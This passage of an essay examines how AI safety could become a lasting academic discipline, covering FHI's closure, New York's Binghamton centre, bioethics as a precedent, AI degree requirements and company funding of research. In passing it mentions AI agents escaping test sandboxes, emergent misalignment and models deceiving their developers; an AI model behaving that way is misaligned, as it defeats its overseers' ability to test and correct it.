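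*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the institute's own account, which Sandberg warns is neither unbiased nor complete. Up to 2016, about 60% of the institute's funding came from the Oxford Martin School, part of the university that supports interdisciplinary research. The reinsurance company Amlin and private donors each supplied about 20%. In 2018, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted £13.3 million. The donation behind it was then the largest in the faculty's history.

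Much of that money went unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and to its hiring freezes. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on appointment panels, and FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint people from disciplines other than philosophy to senior posts. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, FHI's administrators read and wrote 308 emails before they could use the money. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape such restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

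The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. Lead researchers and many junior ones left over the next few years. In late 2023, the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford's side is much harder to establish. In its statement, which Ough prints in full in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" but gave no specific reason for the closure. Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. The faculty's chair declined to comment, so most of the available detail comes from people who worked at FHI. Asterisk,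 the magazine that published Ough's article, also receives money from FHI's largest donor.

Even so, some of the strongest criticism comes from FHI's own people. Sandberg concedes that they did not put enough effort into university politics and sometimes misjudged how the university would take their messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former manager there, wrote that the institute constantly suffered heavily for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 in a letter criticising Bostrom for putting research ahead of relations with Oxford. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

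The institute's reputation suffered again in January 2023, when Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and concluded in August that he was not racist and that his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said the email had nothing to do with the closure.

The quarrels between the institute and its host reflected their different aims. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI had also grown larger than the faculty, had more funding and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Law schools that accepted money for law and economics got research grants and courses their existing professors could use, whereas Oxford's philosophers got a lot of administration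 for work that few of them would have hired anyone to do.

FHI's employment terms made it easy to close. Because dismissing someone at Oxford was almost impossible, it hired people on contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. This let it take chances on unusual people, but it also meant the faculty could close the institute by letting their contracts run out instead of dismissing them.

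Before the closure, senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university. Staff valued their connection with Oxford and were reluctant to leave, and none of the three plans went ahead. A group that wants the option of changing hosts probably needs to get it in writing while relations with its current host are good.

### New York's centre at Binghamton

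New York's new AI safety centre depends much less on a single faculty, because most of its researchers work elsewhere. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) announced it in January, with a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton University graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg. The gift was the largest academic one in Binghamton's history, and SUNY is adding $25 million.

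The centre opened in November 2026 as the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that it brings together more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their own institutions around the state. Its two interim directors come from Cornell Tech and Columbia University. The researchers will test the most advanced AI models on computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private donors and institutions. Greg Morrisett, one of the directors, told CBS News that the problems include how to stop AI agents escaping from their sandboxes, the closed environments where people test them (*Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*).

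This arrangement has two clear advantages over FHI's. The centre didn't have to recruit 80 people before it started, and a tenured professor at Columbia will keep their job even if they publish something the governor dislikes. Few of the 80 would lose their jobs if the centre closed.

For the same reason, the centre has added few permanent posts so far. Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* does list recruiting professors, postdoctoral researchers and students among the centre's aims. If the university endowed the entire $30 million gift, a 4.5% payout would provide $1.35 million a year, enough for six posts at $225,000 each and nothing else. Spending the gift over ten years would provide $3 million a year but leave nothing afterwards.

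The $25 million is unlikely to help much with salaries. EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* describes it as a research capital investment, which normally means buildings and equipment. In return, Binghamton has to bring its branding closer to SUNY's.

Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so unreleased models may be out of its reach. This further weakness is unrelated to the centre's form.

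### Departments close too

Departments last longer than most centres, but some close. Osley-Thomas followed 2,281 science departments at American universities and colleges between 1975 and 2010, and 187 of them (about 8%) closed. Successful research units at the University of California typically last fifteen years. The comparison is loose because some departments in the study opened well after 1975 and had less time to close.

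Biomedical departments closed at about 1.7 times the rate of those in traditional sciences such as physics and chemistry, after adjustment for the university's status, its size and whether it was public. The biomedical group includes subjects such as anatomy, microbiology and biochemistry, and excludes the biomedical engineering departments that the Whitaker Foundation supported. But in a separate analysis of roughly 8,000 departments, Osley-Thomas found that practical subjects, including engineering and business, closed at about twice the rate of the liberal arts.

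The biomedical result depends partly on what counts as a closure. Many anatomy departments added "cell biology" to their names during the 1980s and later dropped "anatomy". A university that does this may only be updating the department's name, or it may be replacing one discipline with another. If these changes count as closures, the ratio rises from 1.7 to 2.2.

The type of university matters more for AI safety, which would probably have its first departments at universities that award doctorates. At those universities, biomedical departments closed at 1.3 times the rate of traditional ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The ratio rose to 1.7, and became statistically significant, only when the renamed anatomy departments were counted as closed. At colleges and universities whose highest degree is a bachelor's or master's, the ratio was about 2.8 even without counting renamed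 departments as closed.

Osley-Thomas's explanation is that universities treat physics or history as part of what makes them universities, but open and close practical departments as demand changes. Biomedical departments had grown used to NIH grants and income from hospital patients, and both came under pressure. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't directly measure demand or how essential each subject seemed. Some old sciences also did badly. Of the 40 departments with botany or zoology in their names, 15 were lost, a higher share than microbiology's 12 out of 55.

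An AI safety department would belong to the more vulnerable group, because it would be new and practical, and universities would create it while public interest in AI was intense. If that interest moved elsewhere, few administrators would consider a university incomplete without AI safety. The department might also survive while its subject changed, as anatomy departments did. A dean could rename it "AI and Society" and fill the next five vacancies with people who study how companies adopt AI.

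### Starting with shared posts

Most universities with any AI safety research have too few people in the field to form a department, so their practical choice is between a centre and shared posts. Shared posts do more to make the field permanent. A $10 million endowment, paying out $450,000 a year, could cover two posts at $225,000 each. If the host departments paid half of each salary, the same money could cover four, perhaps in computer science, law, philosophy and economics. The hosts would then have their own money at stake, as Boston did, and AI safety researchers would have a vote in four departments.

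A small centre can still be useful for sharing computers and bringing the four professors together, as long as nobody's job depends on it. Its director should probably spend more time with the host departments than Bostrom did.

A department makes more sense when a university has around a dozen such professors and wants to hire people no existing department would choose. FHI reached that point but had no way to act on it. Even then, a provost has to be willing to pay the salaries indefinitely, which is much easier to justify if the department teaches students.

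## Building courses, doctorates and jobs for graduates

Somebody has to teach a required course every year, so the university has a reason to keep a professor even without grant money. If the teacher is a research professor, they can also supervise doctoral students, a few of whom will go on to teach the same course at other universities. Turner's test of a discipline covers only the few who become teachers. Other graduates need employers who ask for their training, or students will eventually stop choosing it.

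### How bioethics became a required subject

Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, went through most of these steps in about 15 years. Muehlhauser studied it more thoroughly than any other field in the case studies, but he still describes his account as impressions from a few published histories.

Until the 1960s, Americans mostly left medical ethics to doctors, who took it to mean treating patients competently and professionally. Heart transplants and other new treatments then raised questions that competence could not settle, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most of the medical profession saw ethical analysis as a distraction from practising medicine, so theologians and philosophers took it up, some of them full time.

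Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, in 1969. Its money came mainly from two individual donors, one of them John D. Rockefeller III, and from the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. The centre hired researchers, ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and started the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal.

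The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971 with $1.35 million from the Kennedy Foundation. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. The same foundation paid for a medical ethics programme at Harvard's School of Public Health in 1972 and for the first full programme in a medical school, at the University of Wisconsin, in 1973. Bioethics programmes were therefore training people before medical schools had much use for them.

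In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. Fifteen taught nothing on the subject, 56 touched on it in courses such as psychiatry or legal medicine, and about a third offered an elective. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics during the first two years.

Publishers had no market for a textbook when no school required the subject, and the medical profession had not produced one. Teachers of the new courses turned to *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which came out of the Kennedy Institute. As a result, medical students learned to discuss cases in terms of the book's four principles (autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and doing good) instead of the American Medical Association's code.

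Hospitals changed even faster. In a 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds, only 4.3% had an ethics committee, a group that advises on hard decisions such as when to stop treatment. Most of these committees dated from around 1977, the year after a court ruling on whether doctors could disconnect Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a coma, from a respirator. A presidential commission then encouraged other hospitals to set up committees and published a model law for doing so. By 1985, 60% of hospitals had one. The two figures may come from different kinds of hospital, which would exaggerate the increase, but the share clearly rose.

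Accreditation and similar rules came after most hospitals and medical schools had already changed, but the rules made the demand permanent. In 1988, the body that accredits American hospitals began to require an ethics committee or an equivalent. The association of medical colleges made ethics a learning goal in 1998, and a 2008 survey found that all 59 schools in its data required bioethics.

An ethics committee creates less demand for bioethics graduates than a job does, because most of its members are doctors, nurses, lawyers or chaplains who already have other work. But these members needed someone to teach them how to reason about a case, and bioethicists were available to do it.

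Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent $10–20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. They mostly paid for obvious things, such as institutes, workshops and courses, and were lucky that so much came of it. The field would probably have grown much more slowly without them.

### The vacuum doctors left, and whether computer science has left one

Transplants and other new technologies troubled Europeans as much as Americans, so they cannot explain why bioethics began in the United States. Muehlhauser finds Robert Baker's explanation the most compelling. Baker argues in *Before Bioethics* (2013) that the American medical profession had stopped giving authoritative guidance on ethics. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles. When courts, legislators and officials needed answers, organised medicine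 had none to give, so they went to outsiders.

European medical organisations kept their authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities, and Britain's National Health Service quietly reserved dialysis for younger patients. Bioethicists in both countries had much less influence. The explanation fits these cases well, but the United States, unlike these countries, also had foundations ready to pay for the alternative.

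Computer science has not given up safety so completely. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society, issues guidelines for computer science degrees about every ten years. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2013 guidelines gave AI no core teaching hours, while the latest give it 12 of 270, some of them for its effects on society. But the guidelines are only advice, whereas a medical school that ignored its accreditor would be in serious trouble. Muzny and colleagues found no record of a university applying the ACM guidelines to its whole curriculum.

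Theologians offered medicine skills that doctors mostly lacked and did not want to learn. But technical AI safety uses machine learning, which computer science departments already teach, so they can claim the subject whenever students or funders make it worthwhile. AI safety would then resemble European bioethics, with the established profession in charge and specialists in a supporting role. The research might still get done, but it would not need a separate department.

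Computer science covers research on people less well. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents from every background thought that research with human subjects was valuable, for example to find out whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. But technical researchers valued it less than the others did, and worked across disciplines less often. A department that trained people to run such studies as well as to test models would be harder for computer science to replace.

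In AI safety, universities also have competitors that they did not have in bioethics. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous can ask its own AI security institute, a nonprofit evaluator or the company that built the model. If these organisations become the accepted authorities before universities do, they may have little need for professors.

### What new AI degrees require

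American universities are creating AI degrees quickly, which gives them an opportunity to include safety in the curriculum. Muzny and colleagues searched the websites of 569 institutions, which produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. They found 73 AI majors in April 2026, up from 62 at the end of January. Of the 66 that published their full requirements, 92% require a general AI course, 77% require machine learning and 37.9% require a course on the ethics of AI. Among AI minors, which are shorter secondary subjects, only 24.1% require an ethics course. The study sorted AI courses into 13 types, none of which is safety.

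The Los Angeles Times' *USC and UCLA bet big on AI* gives a higher estimate, that nearly all the new programmes require ethics. The newspaper looked at fewer universities, and it may have counted general ethics courses that Muzny and colleagues left out. At the University of Southern California (USC), every student in the new AI major takes a semester of ethics. The syllabus covers who is responsible when a self-driving car hurts someone, how bias enters policing algorithms, and the hidden human labour behind supposedly automated systems. These topics fit the broad definition of AI safety, but a student could understand all three without knowing how to test whether a model is deceiving its developers.

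The University of Maryland is introducing two AI degrees with a similar emphasis. Together they offer 11 specialisations, none of which has "safety" in its name. The arts degree has seven, including ethics and "law, policy and governance", and the science degree, which starts in autumn 2027, has four, including "AI, society and decision making" (University of Maryland (2026)).

The University of Chicago's *UChicago launches new master's degree in applied AI* (2026) describes a nine-month degree whose first students start in autumn 2027. They will take five electives and four core courses, including "AI security, safety and governance". Every graduate will therefore have studied AI safety, but only as part of one course in nine, which also covers security and governance.

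The director of Chicago's master's degree is a senior instructional professor, and another member of its staff is an associate clinical professor. Universities usually create such posts for teaching and professional training, and the people who hold them seldom supervise doctorates. A required course taught only by such staff could run for decades without producing anyone qualified to become a research professor in AI safety. Chicago has separately announced a nearly $200 million effort to recruit, retain and support 20 leading scholars from any discipline who use AI and computation. A safety researcher hired through that effort could both teach the master's course and supervise doctoral students.

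Even if every AI major required a safety course, the requirement would create few new posts. USC expects about 50 new students a year in its AI major, so one class a year would be enough. If a professor teaches three courses a year, that class accounts for a third of a post. Across 73 majors of the same size, the requirement would occupy about 24 professors. Requiring the course of all computer science students would create many more posts, but a much larger group of professors would have to agree to it.

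A quicker option is a concentration, a set of related courses within an existing degree. Concentrations made up 118 of the 361 AI programmes in the American survey, more than any other kind. Muzny and colleagues suggest this is because a concentration faces fewer administrative barriers than a new degree. Michael Horn, who studies education at Harvard, told the Los Angeles Times that a course could be out of date by the time a university approved it. But computing educators seem open to more ambitious degrees. Those consulted for *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) wanted a dedicated AI major to differ considerably from AI teaching within computer science, including in the breadth and depth of its ethics teaching.

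### Single courses and their textbooks

Most university teaching in AI safety still consists of separate optional courses. In winter 2024, the teacher of an alignment course in Toronto believed this was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course (*About This Course*). About half the course covered idealised models of powerful AI, and the rest covered practical techniques for language models.

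*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) compares a selection of later courses, including ones at Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. The university courses tended to have the same three parts: how the models work, the main safety concepts, and practice at designing tests and analysing failures. Japanese courses concentrated more on ethics and gave students less technical practice.

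Tan and colleagues then taught a seven-week course in Japan, with no programming, to 35 students from mixed backgrounds. Each group chose a type of AI failure, such as hallucination, planned how to test for it and proposed remedies. Of the 19 students who answered a survey afterwards, 84% said they had at least partly learned to reason about ethics and safety. This is weak evidence that they had, because nobody tested them and nearly half the class did not answer. One project led to a paper at a workshop of a major machine learning conference.

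Harvard's first AI safety course, which Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025, required much more technical work. To get in, students had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They then recreated a published paper with a small change, and finished with a conference-style paper and a poster. Barak reimbursed groups up to about $500 per final project, and most spent far less.

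According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, 274 people filled in an interest form and the class had 69 students. The assistant put a great deal of time into the course, including individual meetings with most of the project groups, and doubts that the format would have worked as well with undergraduates. Teaching all 274 would take several more people who knew the field. In a comment on the article, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving offered to help other universities with the administrative costs of running the course.

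An optional course can disappear when its teacher loses interest or moves, because the department doesn't have to find someone else to teach it. Scott Niekum taught AI alignment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in spring 2026 (Niekum (2026), in *CS 690S*) and again that autumn (UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026)). Elad Hazan's list of courses shows a Princeton seminar on AI safety and alignment only in autumn 2023 (Hazan, in *Teaching*), though somebody else may have taught it since.

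Lists of courses can also make a university's commitment look larger than it is. Stanford's list of AI safety courses includes robot autonomy, feedback control and state estimation, which engineers need to build reliable machines and would have studied anyway. By contrast, MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week reading group that covers misalignment directly but sets no work outside its weekly meetings.

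AI safety already has the textbooks that medical ethics lacked in 1972. Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is free to read and combines machine learning with safety engineering and economics, for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates. The AI Safety Atlas is another textbook, and its *AI Safety Courses* lists courses at the University of British Columbia and the École normale supérieure in Paris that use its materials. The Atlas's developers wrote on the donation platform Manifund that they intend the whole book for semester-long courses.

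If many universities began to require AI safety courses at once, one of these books could shape the field as *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* shaped bioethics. That would add to the risk of settling the field's methods too early.

### Doctoral centres and fellowships

Britain has gone furthest in training doctoral students in cohorts. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, awarded £117 million to 12 AI doctoral training centres, including York's, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts*. Partners added £110 million in cash, equipment and staff time (UKRI, 2023). The public money averages £9.75 million per centre, or about £160,000 per student if each centre trains 60, as York plans to.

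York recruits from law, philosophy, economics and health sciences as well as computing, and runs a programming course before the first term for those who need it. According to the university's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*, students also spend time working with some of the centre's more than thirty partners, which include companies, regulators and charities. Some partners expect to offer jobs to graduates. This is the closest thing AI safety has to employers asking for a doctorate in the subject, but the first students are still partway through, so nobody yet knows how many of those jobs will appear.

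UKRI pays for five intakes, and what happens after them depends on the university. King's College London led the earlier UKRI centre in safe and trusted AI with Imperial College London, and has since built its own doctoral programme on that work, with supervisors from computing, digital humanities and law (King's College London's *STaR-AI*). The old programme centred on symbolic AI, while the new one covers social and legal questions as well as technical ones. King's is an encouraging example of a university wanting to continue after a grant, but how much of the original training survives will depend on the new programme's size.

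Other doctoral centres teach safety without specialising in it. At Oxford, any student can attend a week of lectures on AI safety and alignment, but only students from one doctoral centre can attend the practical sessions (University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment*).

Fellowships outside universities train far more people. MATS reports 446 fellows in four years, and in 2026 it moved to three fellowships a year. If each took about 120 people, MATS would train about 360 a year, or 30 times York's intake. The summer 2026 fellowship lasted 12 weeks and provided a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and a research manager.

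MATS reports that about 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded organisations in the area. The programme selects people who already want such careers, so many would probably have found similar work without it. The 123 people who chose to answer a 2025 MATS alumni survey were also disproportionately successful and engaged, according to an analysis of the survey.

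Fellowships are good for the field but may slow its growth into a discipline. If a company or nonprofit will hire someone after 12 weeks of training, that person has little reason to spend four years on a doctorate. But universities rarely give professorships to people without one. A university could recruit doctoral students among recent fellows and let them continue their projects. It would get applicants with research experience, and some of them could later teach the courses that now depend on a single professor.

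### Laws and standards that need evaluators

A law can give employers a lasting reason to hire people who know how to test AI systems. The clearest existing requirement is in New York City, where since 2023 employers who use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. This creates paid work, but a statistician can do it without training in AI safety.

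The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Tan and colleagues note that it classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements for documentation, robustness and human oversight. Companies need people who can meet these requirements, but the Act creates more work for compliance staff than for independent auditors because it lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

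The EU's 2025 code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable general-purpose models, with some exceptions. One exception applies when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. A shortage of trained people could therefore leave models without an outside test, which gives European governments a practical reason to pay for doctorates in AI safety.

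California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Companies can also pay auditors to certify that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This certification is voluntary too, and mainly concerns a company's procedures, so an auditor could approve those procedures without testing a model for deception.

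None of these rules yet does for AI safety what hospital accreditation did for bioethics. The most useful change would be to require an outside evaluation before release and to specify what the evaluator must know. Universities could then design a degree around that requirement. The degree would need to teach more than the current rules require, or its graduates could complete a checklist but miss a new kind of failure.

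### Journals, conferences and tenure

A professor hired to teach these courses also has to publish in venues the tenure committee respects. The field's own conferences are still new. Ethics researchers have two established conferences, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and one on AI, ethics and society (AIES). Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the newer annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, because it also attracts many technical safety researchers.

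A new institute can start a journal its field comes to rely on, as the Hastings Center did with the *Hastings Center Report*. But the German disciplines Habinek studied became established in universities without professional associations, and a new journal may do little for a junior professor whose colleagues have never heard of it. For now, it is safer to publish technical work at the main machine learning conferences and use specialist meetings to find collaborators.

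Reviewers may still disagree about what counts as good evidence. Researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues disagreed about which studies of people produce valid results, and some described tension with supervisors or institutions over methods. The respondents had worked in the field for an average of 4.4 years, less than the usual probation before tenure. A committee that wants letters from senior experts in AI safety will therefore have few people to ask, and may have to rely on professors from neighbouring fields.

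Published tenure criteria that mention AI safety are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which covers research combining neuroscience with AI. In it, students and postdoctoral researchers said one of their field's weaknesses was how hiring and grant decisions evaluate contributions to ethics and safety.

The problem is most serious for work that universities are well placed to do. Harvard's head teaching assistant concluded from the course that academics should take published safety results and test when they fail to hold. A professor who spends two years showing that a popular method fails on newer models has done valuable work, but a tenure committee may regard it as only a replication. A department that agrees to count such work towards tenure should say so in the appointment letter, since the dean and half the committee may have changed by the time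 of the decision.

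## What company funding does to research

A department may agree to reward a professor for showing that a popular safety method fails on newer models. But if the company behind the method pays for two of the professor's doctoral students, the professor has a reason to study something else. Company money could change which questions researchers ask, what results they get, which results they publish and whom universities hire, and showing each effect requires a different kind of evidence.

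| Possible effect | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| On questions | A professor with a company grant studies how well models follow instructions, and drops a project on whether chatbots manipulate people | The topics of applicants who narrowly won a grant and of those who narrowly lost |
| On results | A company-funded test rates a model as safer than other tests do | Teams with different funders running the same test on the same model |
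| On publication | A team finds that its funder's method fails and never writes the paper | A register of studies that researchers fill in before they have results |
| On hiring | A department prefers the candidate who brings company grants | Careers before and after a change in funding that the researchers did not cause |

Comparing researchers who have company money with those who don't proves little by itself about the effect of funding, because companies choose whom to fund. If a company gives grants only to people who already like its approach, its grantees will favor that approach more than other researchers do, even if the money changed nobody's mind.

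### Drug trials with the same drugs and different sponsors

Medicine has the best evidence on how company funding affects results. Most reports of drug trials declare who paid, and trials within one area are often similar enough to compare, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. In its 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, brought together 75 papers that had made such comparisons. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

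In a Cochrane review, company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other trials had favourable results, about 64% of the company-sponsored ones would. Company-sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The review had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to draw a useful conclusion.

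The company-sponsored trials did as well as the others on most standard measures of method, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A referee who checked only for the usual signs of quality would have missed the bias.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern in a later sample of highly cited trials. Of the trials funded only by companies, 92% favoured the company's treatment, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Other funders may restrain a company, or companies may prefer to pay the whole cost of testing their most promising products.

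Companies could get better results just by testing better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against each other but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

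Overall, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Its chance of being the best drug in the trial rose by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39%. The sponsored trials resembled the others in length, dose and type of patient, and adjusting for these made little difference.

Most of the gap came from which trials were published. Manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published when the manufacturer's drug had done well, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other research practices were changing at the time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

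Anyone who read only the published trials would therefore have thought that company funding affected results, when the difference came largely from which trials were published. The same thing could easily happen in AI safety, where the main conferences do not require researchers to register their experiments. If a company-funded group tries a monitoring method on ten models and the method fails on four, the group can publish a paper about the other six without writing anything false. Navaie's rules on publishing plans and reporting failed experiments would make this harder.

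### How sponsors steer a field's questions

A company can make the research literature more favourable to it by influencing which questions get studied, without changing anyone's results. A search of medical and scientific databases up to September 2017 found 36 studies of how company sponsorship affects the choice of research questions. Nineteen compared the topics of sponsored and unsponsored work, and found that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, which described strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The other ten asked researchers, who were generally aware that sponsors could influence their choice of questions.

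The food industry is a typical case. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research projects that food companies sponsored. Of these projects, 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity and diabetes, while only 10% looked at highly processed food.

The tobacco companies' motives are unusually well documented because lawsuits forced them to make their documents public. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that the industry's research council boasted in 1986 of having spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often decided what to fund, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous but funded research into whether keeping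 pet birds causes lung cancer.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies, but they call the analogy imperfect and do not claim that technology companies set out to influence universities. No lawsuit has produced documents that would settle whether they did. The evidence on milder forms of influence is also more mixed than the tobacco comparison suggests. According to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on*, studies disagree about whether commercial ties skew what universities work on. Many of these studies rely on surveys and interviews, and researchers may not notice what has influenced them.

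Research on social media is probably the closest parallel to AI safety, because it involves some of the same companies and depends on them for data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken money from them or written papers with their employees within the last three to five years, depending on the journal's disclosure rules. They found such a tie for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of them revealed one.

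The ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation, which often involves experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Research on mental health and on political behaviour had about the expected share. This pattern would suit companies that would rather blame users than their own designs, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or chose researchers whose interests already suited them.

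A few researchers had most of the ties. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any, and the top 10% accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie. Among the academics who edited the articles, 34% had one, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only about one article in five had no tie among its authors, editors or reviewers. A tie can be as slight as one joint paper with a Google employee, so this doesn't show that companies controlled the other four in five. But AI safety has even fewer senior people to act as editors and referees, and a company could form ties with most of them at little cost.

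### What happens when public money disappears

The best evidence on what happens when company money replaces public money comes from funding cuts that individual researchers did not cause. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) followed about 18,000 people who had worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. Federal funding for a narrow field, such as cardiovascular research, sometimes fell temporarily by 40% or more. The study compared people in those fields, before and after the cut, with people in fields that never had one.

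After a cut, researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the missing papers tended to be more basic and more highly cited. A researcher's chance of being named an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, though the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. The chance of founding a high-technology company fell by about 80% of its average level.

Company money helps explain why there were fewer papers but more patents. This money rose by 29% in fields that received any private funding. Research contracts with companies give the sponsor broad rights over the researcher's discoveries, while federal grants usually do not. Of the patents from this research that private firms owned, more than 40% belonged to a firm that had funded the researcher, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

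However, researchers' total funding fell by 14% at the same time as its source changed, and a professor with less money will probably publish less regardless of who provides it. A shortage of money doesn't easily explain the extra patents, so the source of the money probably mattered too. The study also counted papers in PubMed, a biomedical database, so its results are a poor guide to computer science. AI safety researchers seldom patent their work, and a company that wanted to keep a new method for itself would be more likely to ask for confidentiality than for a patent.

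Company funding can also give a government an excuse to cut its own. In 2004, the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, and gave the growth of company funding as one reason. A company grant that at first adds to a university's research money may, a few years later, only replace government money it has lost.

The source of funding also seems to affect careers. An earlier version of the study, *The Color of Money*, found that researchers with a larger federal share of funding were more likely to stay in universities and less likely to join an established firm. A larger private share had the opposite effect. Gross's *Retreating from Science* found something similar after American military funding for university research fell nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Young scientists who had military money in 1970 were more likely than their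 peers to leave universities, and many went to industry.

Both studies concern who leaves, so neither shows whether hiring committees prefer candidates with company grants. Such a preference would have more influence on the kind of AI safety professor a university hires.

### How many AI researchers have had company money

In the best-known count, Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. Of the 49 who had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI between January 2015 and April 2020, 19 had received such money, 14 apparently had not, and 16 had not put enough information online to tell.

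Abdalla and Abdalla report 58%, which is 19 of the 33 people whose funding histories were known. They left out the other 16, so the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. When they also counted past jobs at the companies and company money for doctoral or postdoctoral work, the figure rose to 97% of the 33, or 65% of all 49. Under that broader measure, a summer internship at Google 15 years earlier counts the same as a current grant.

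Among AI professors in general, 58% of those with known funding histories had received direct company funding, about the same share as among ethics researchers. The count therefore gives no sign that companies were seeking out ethics researchers in particular.

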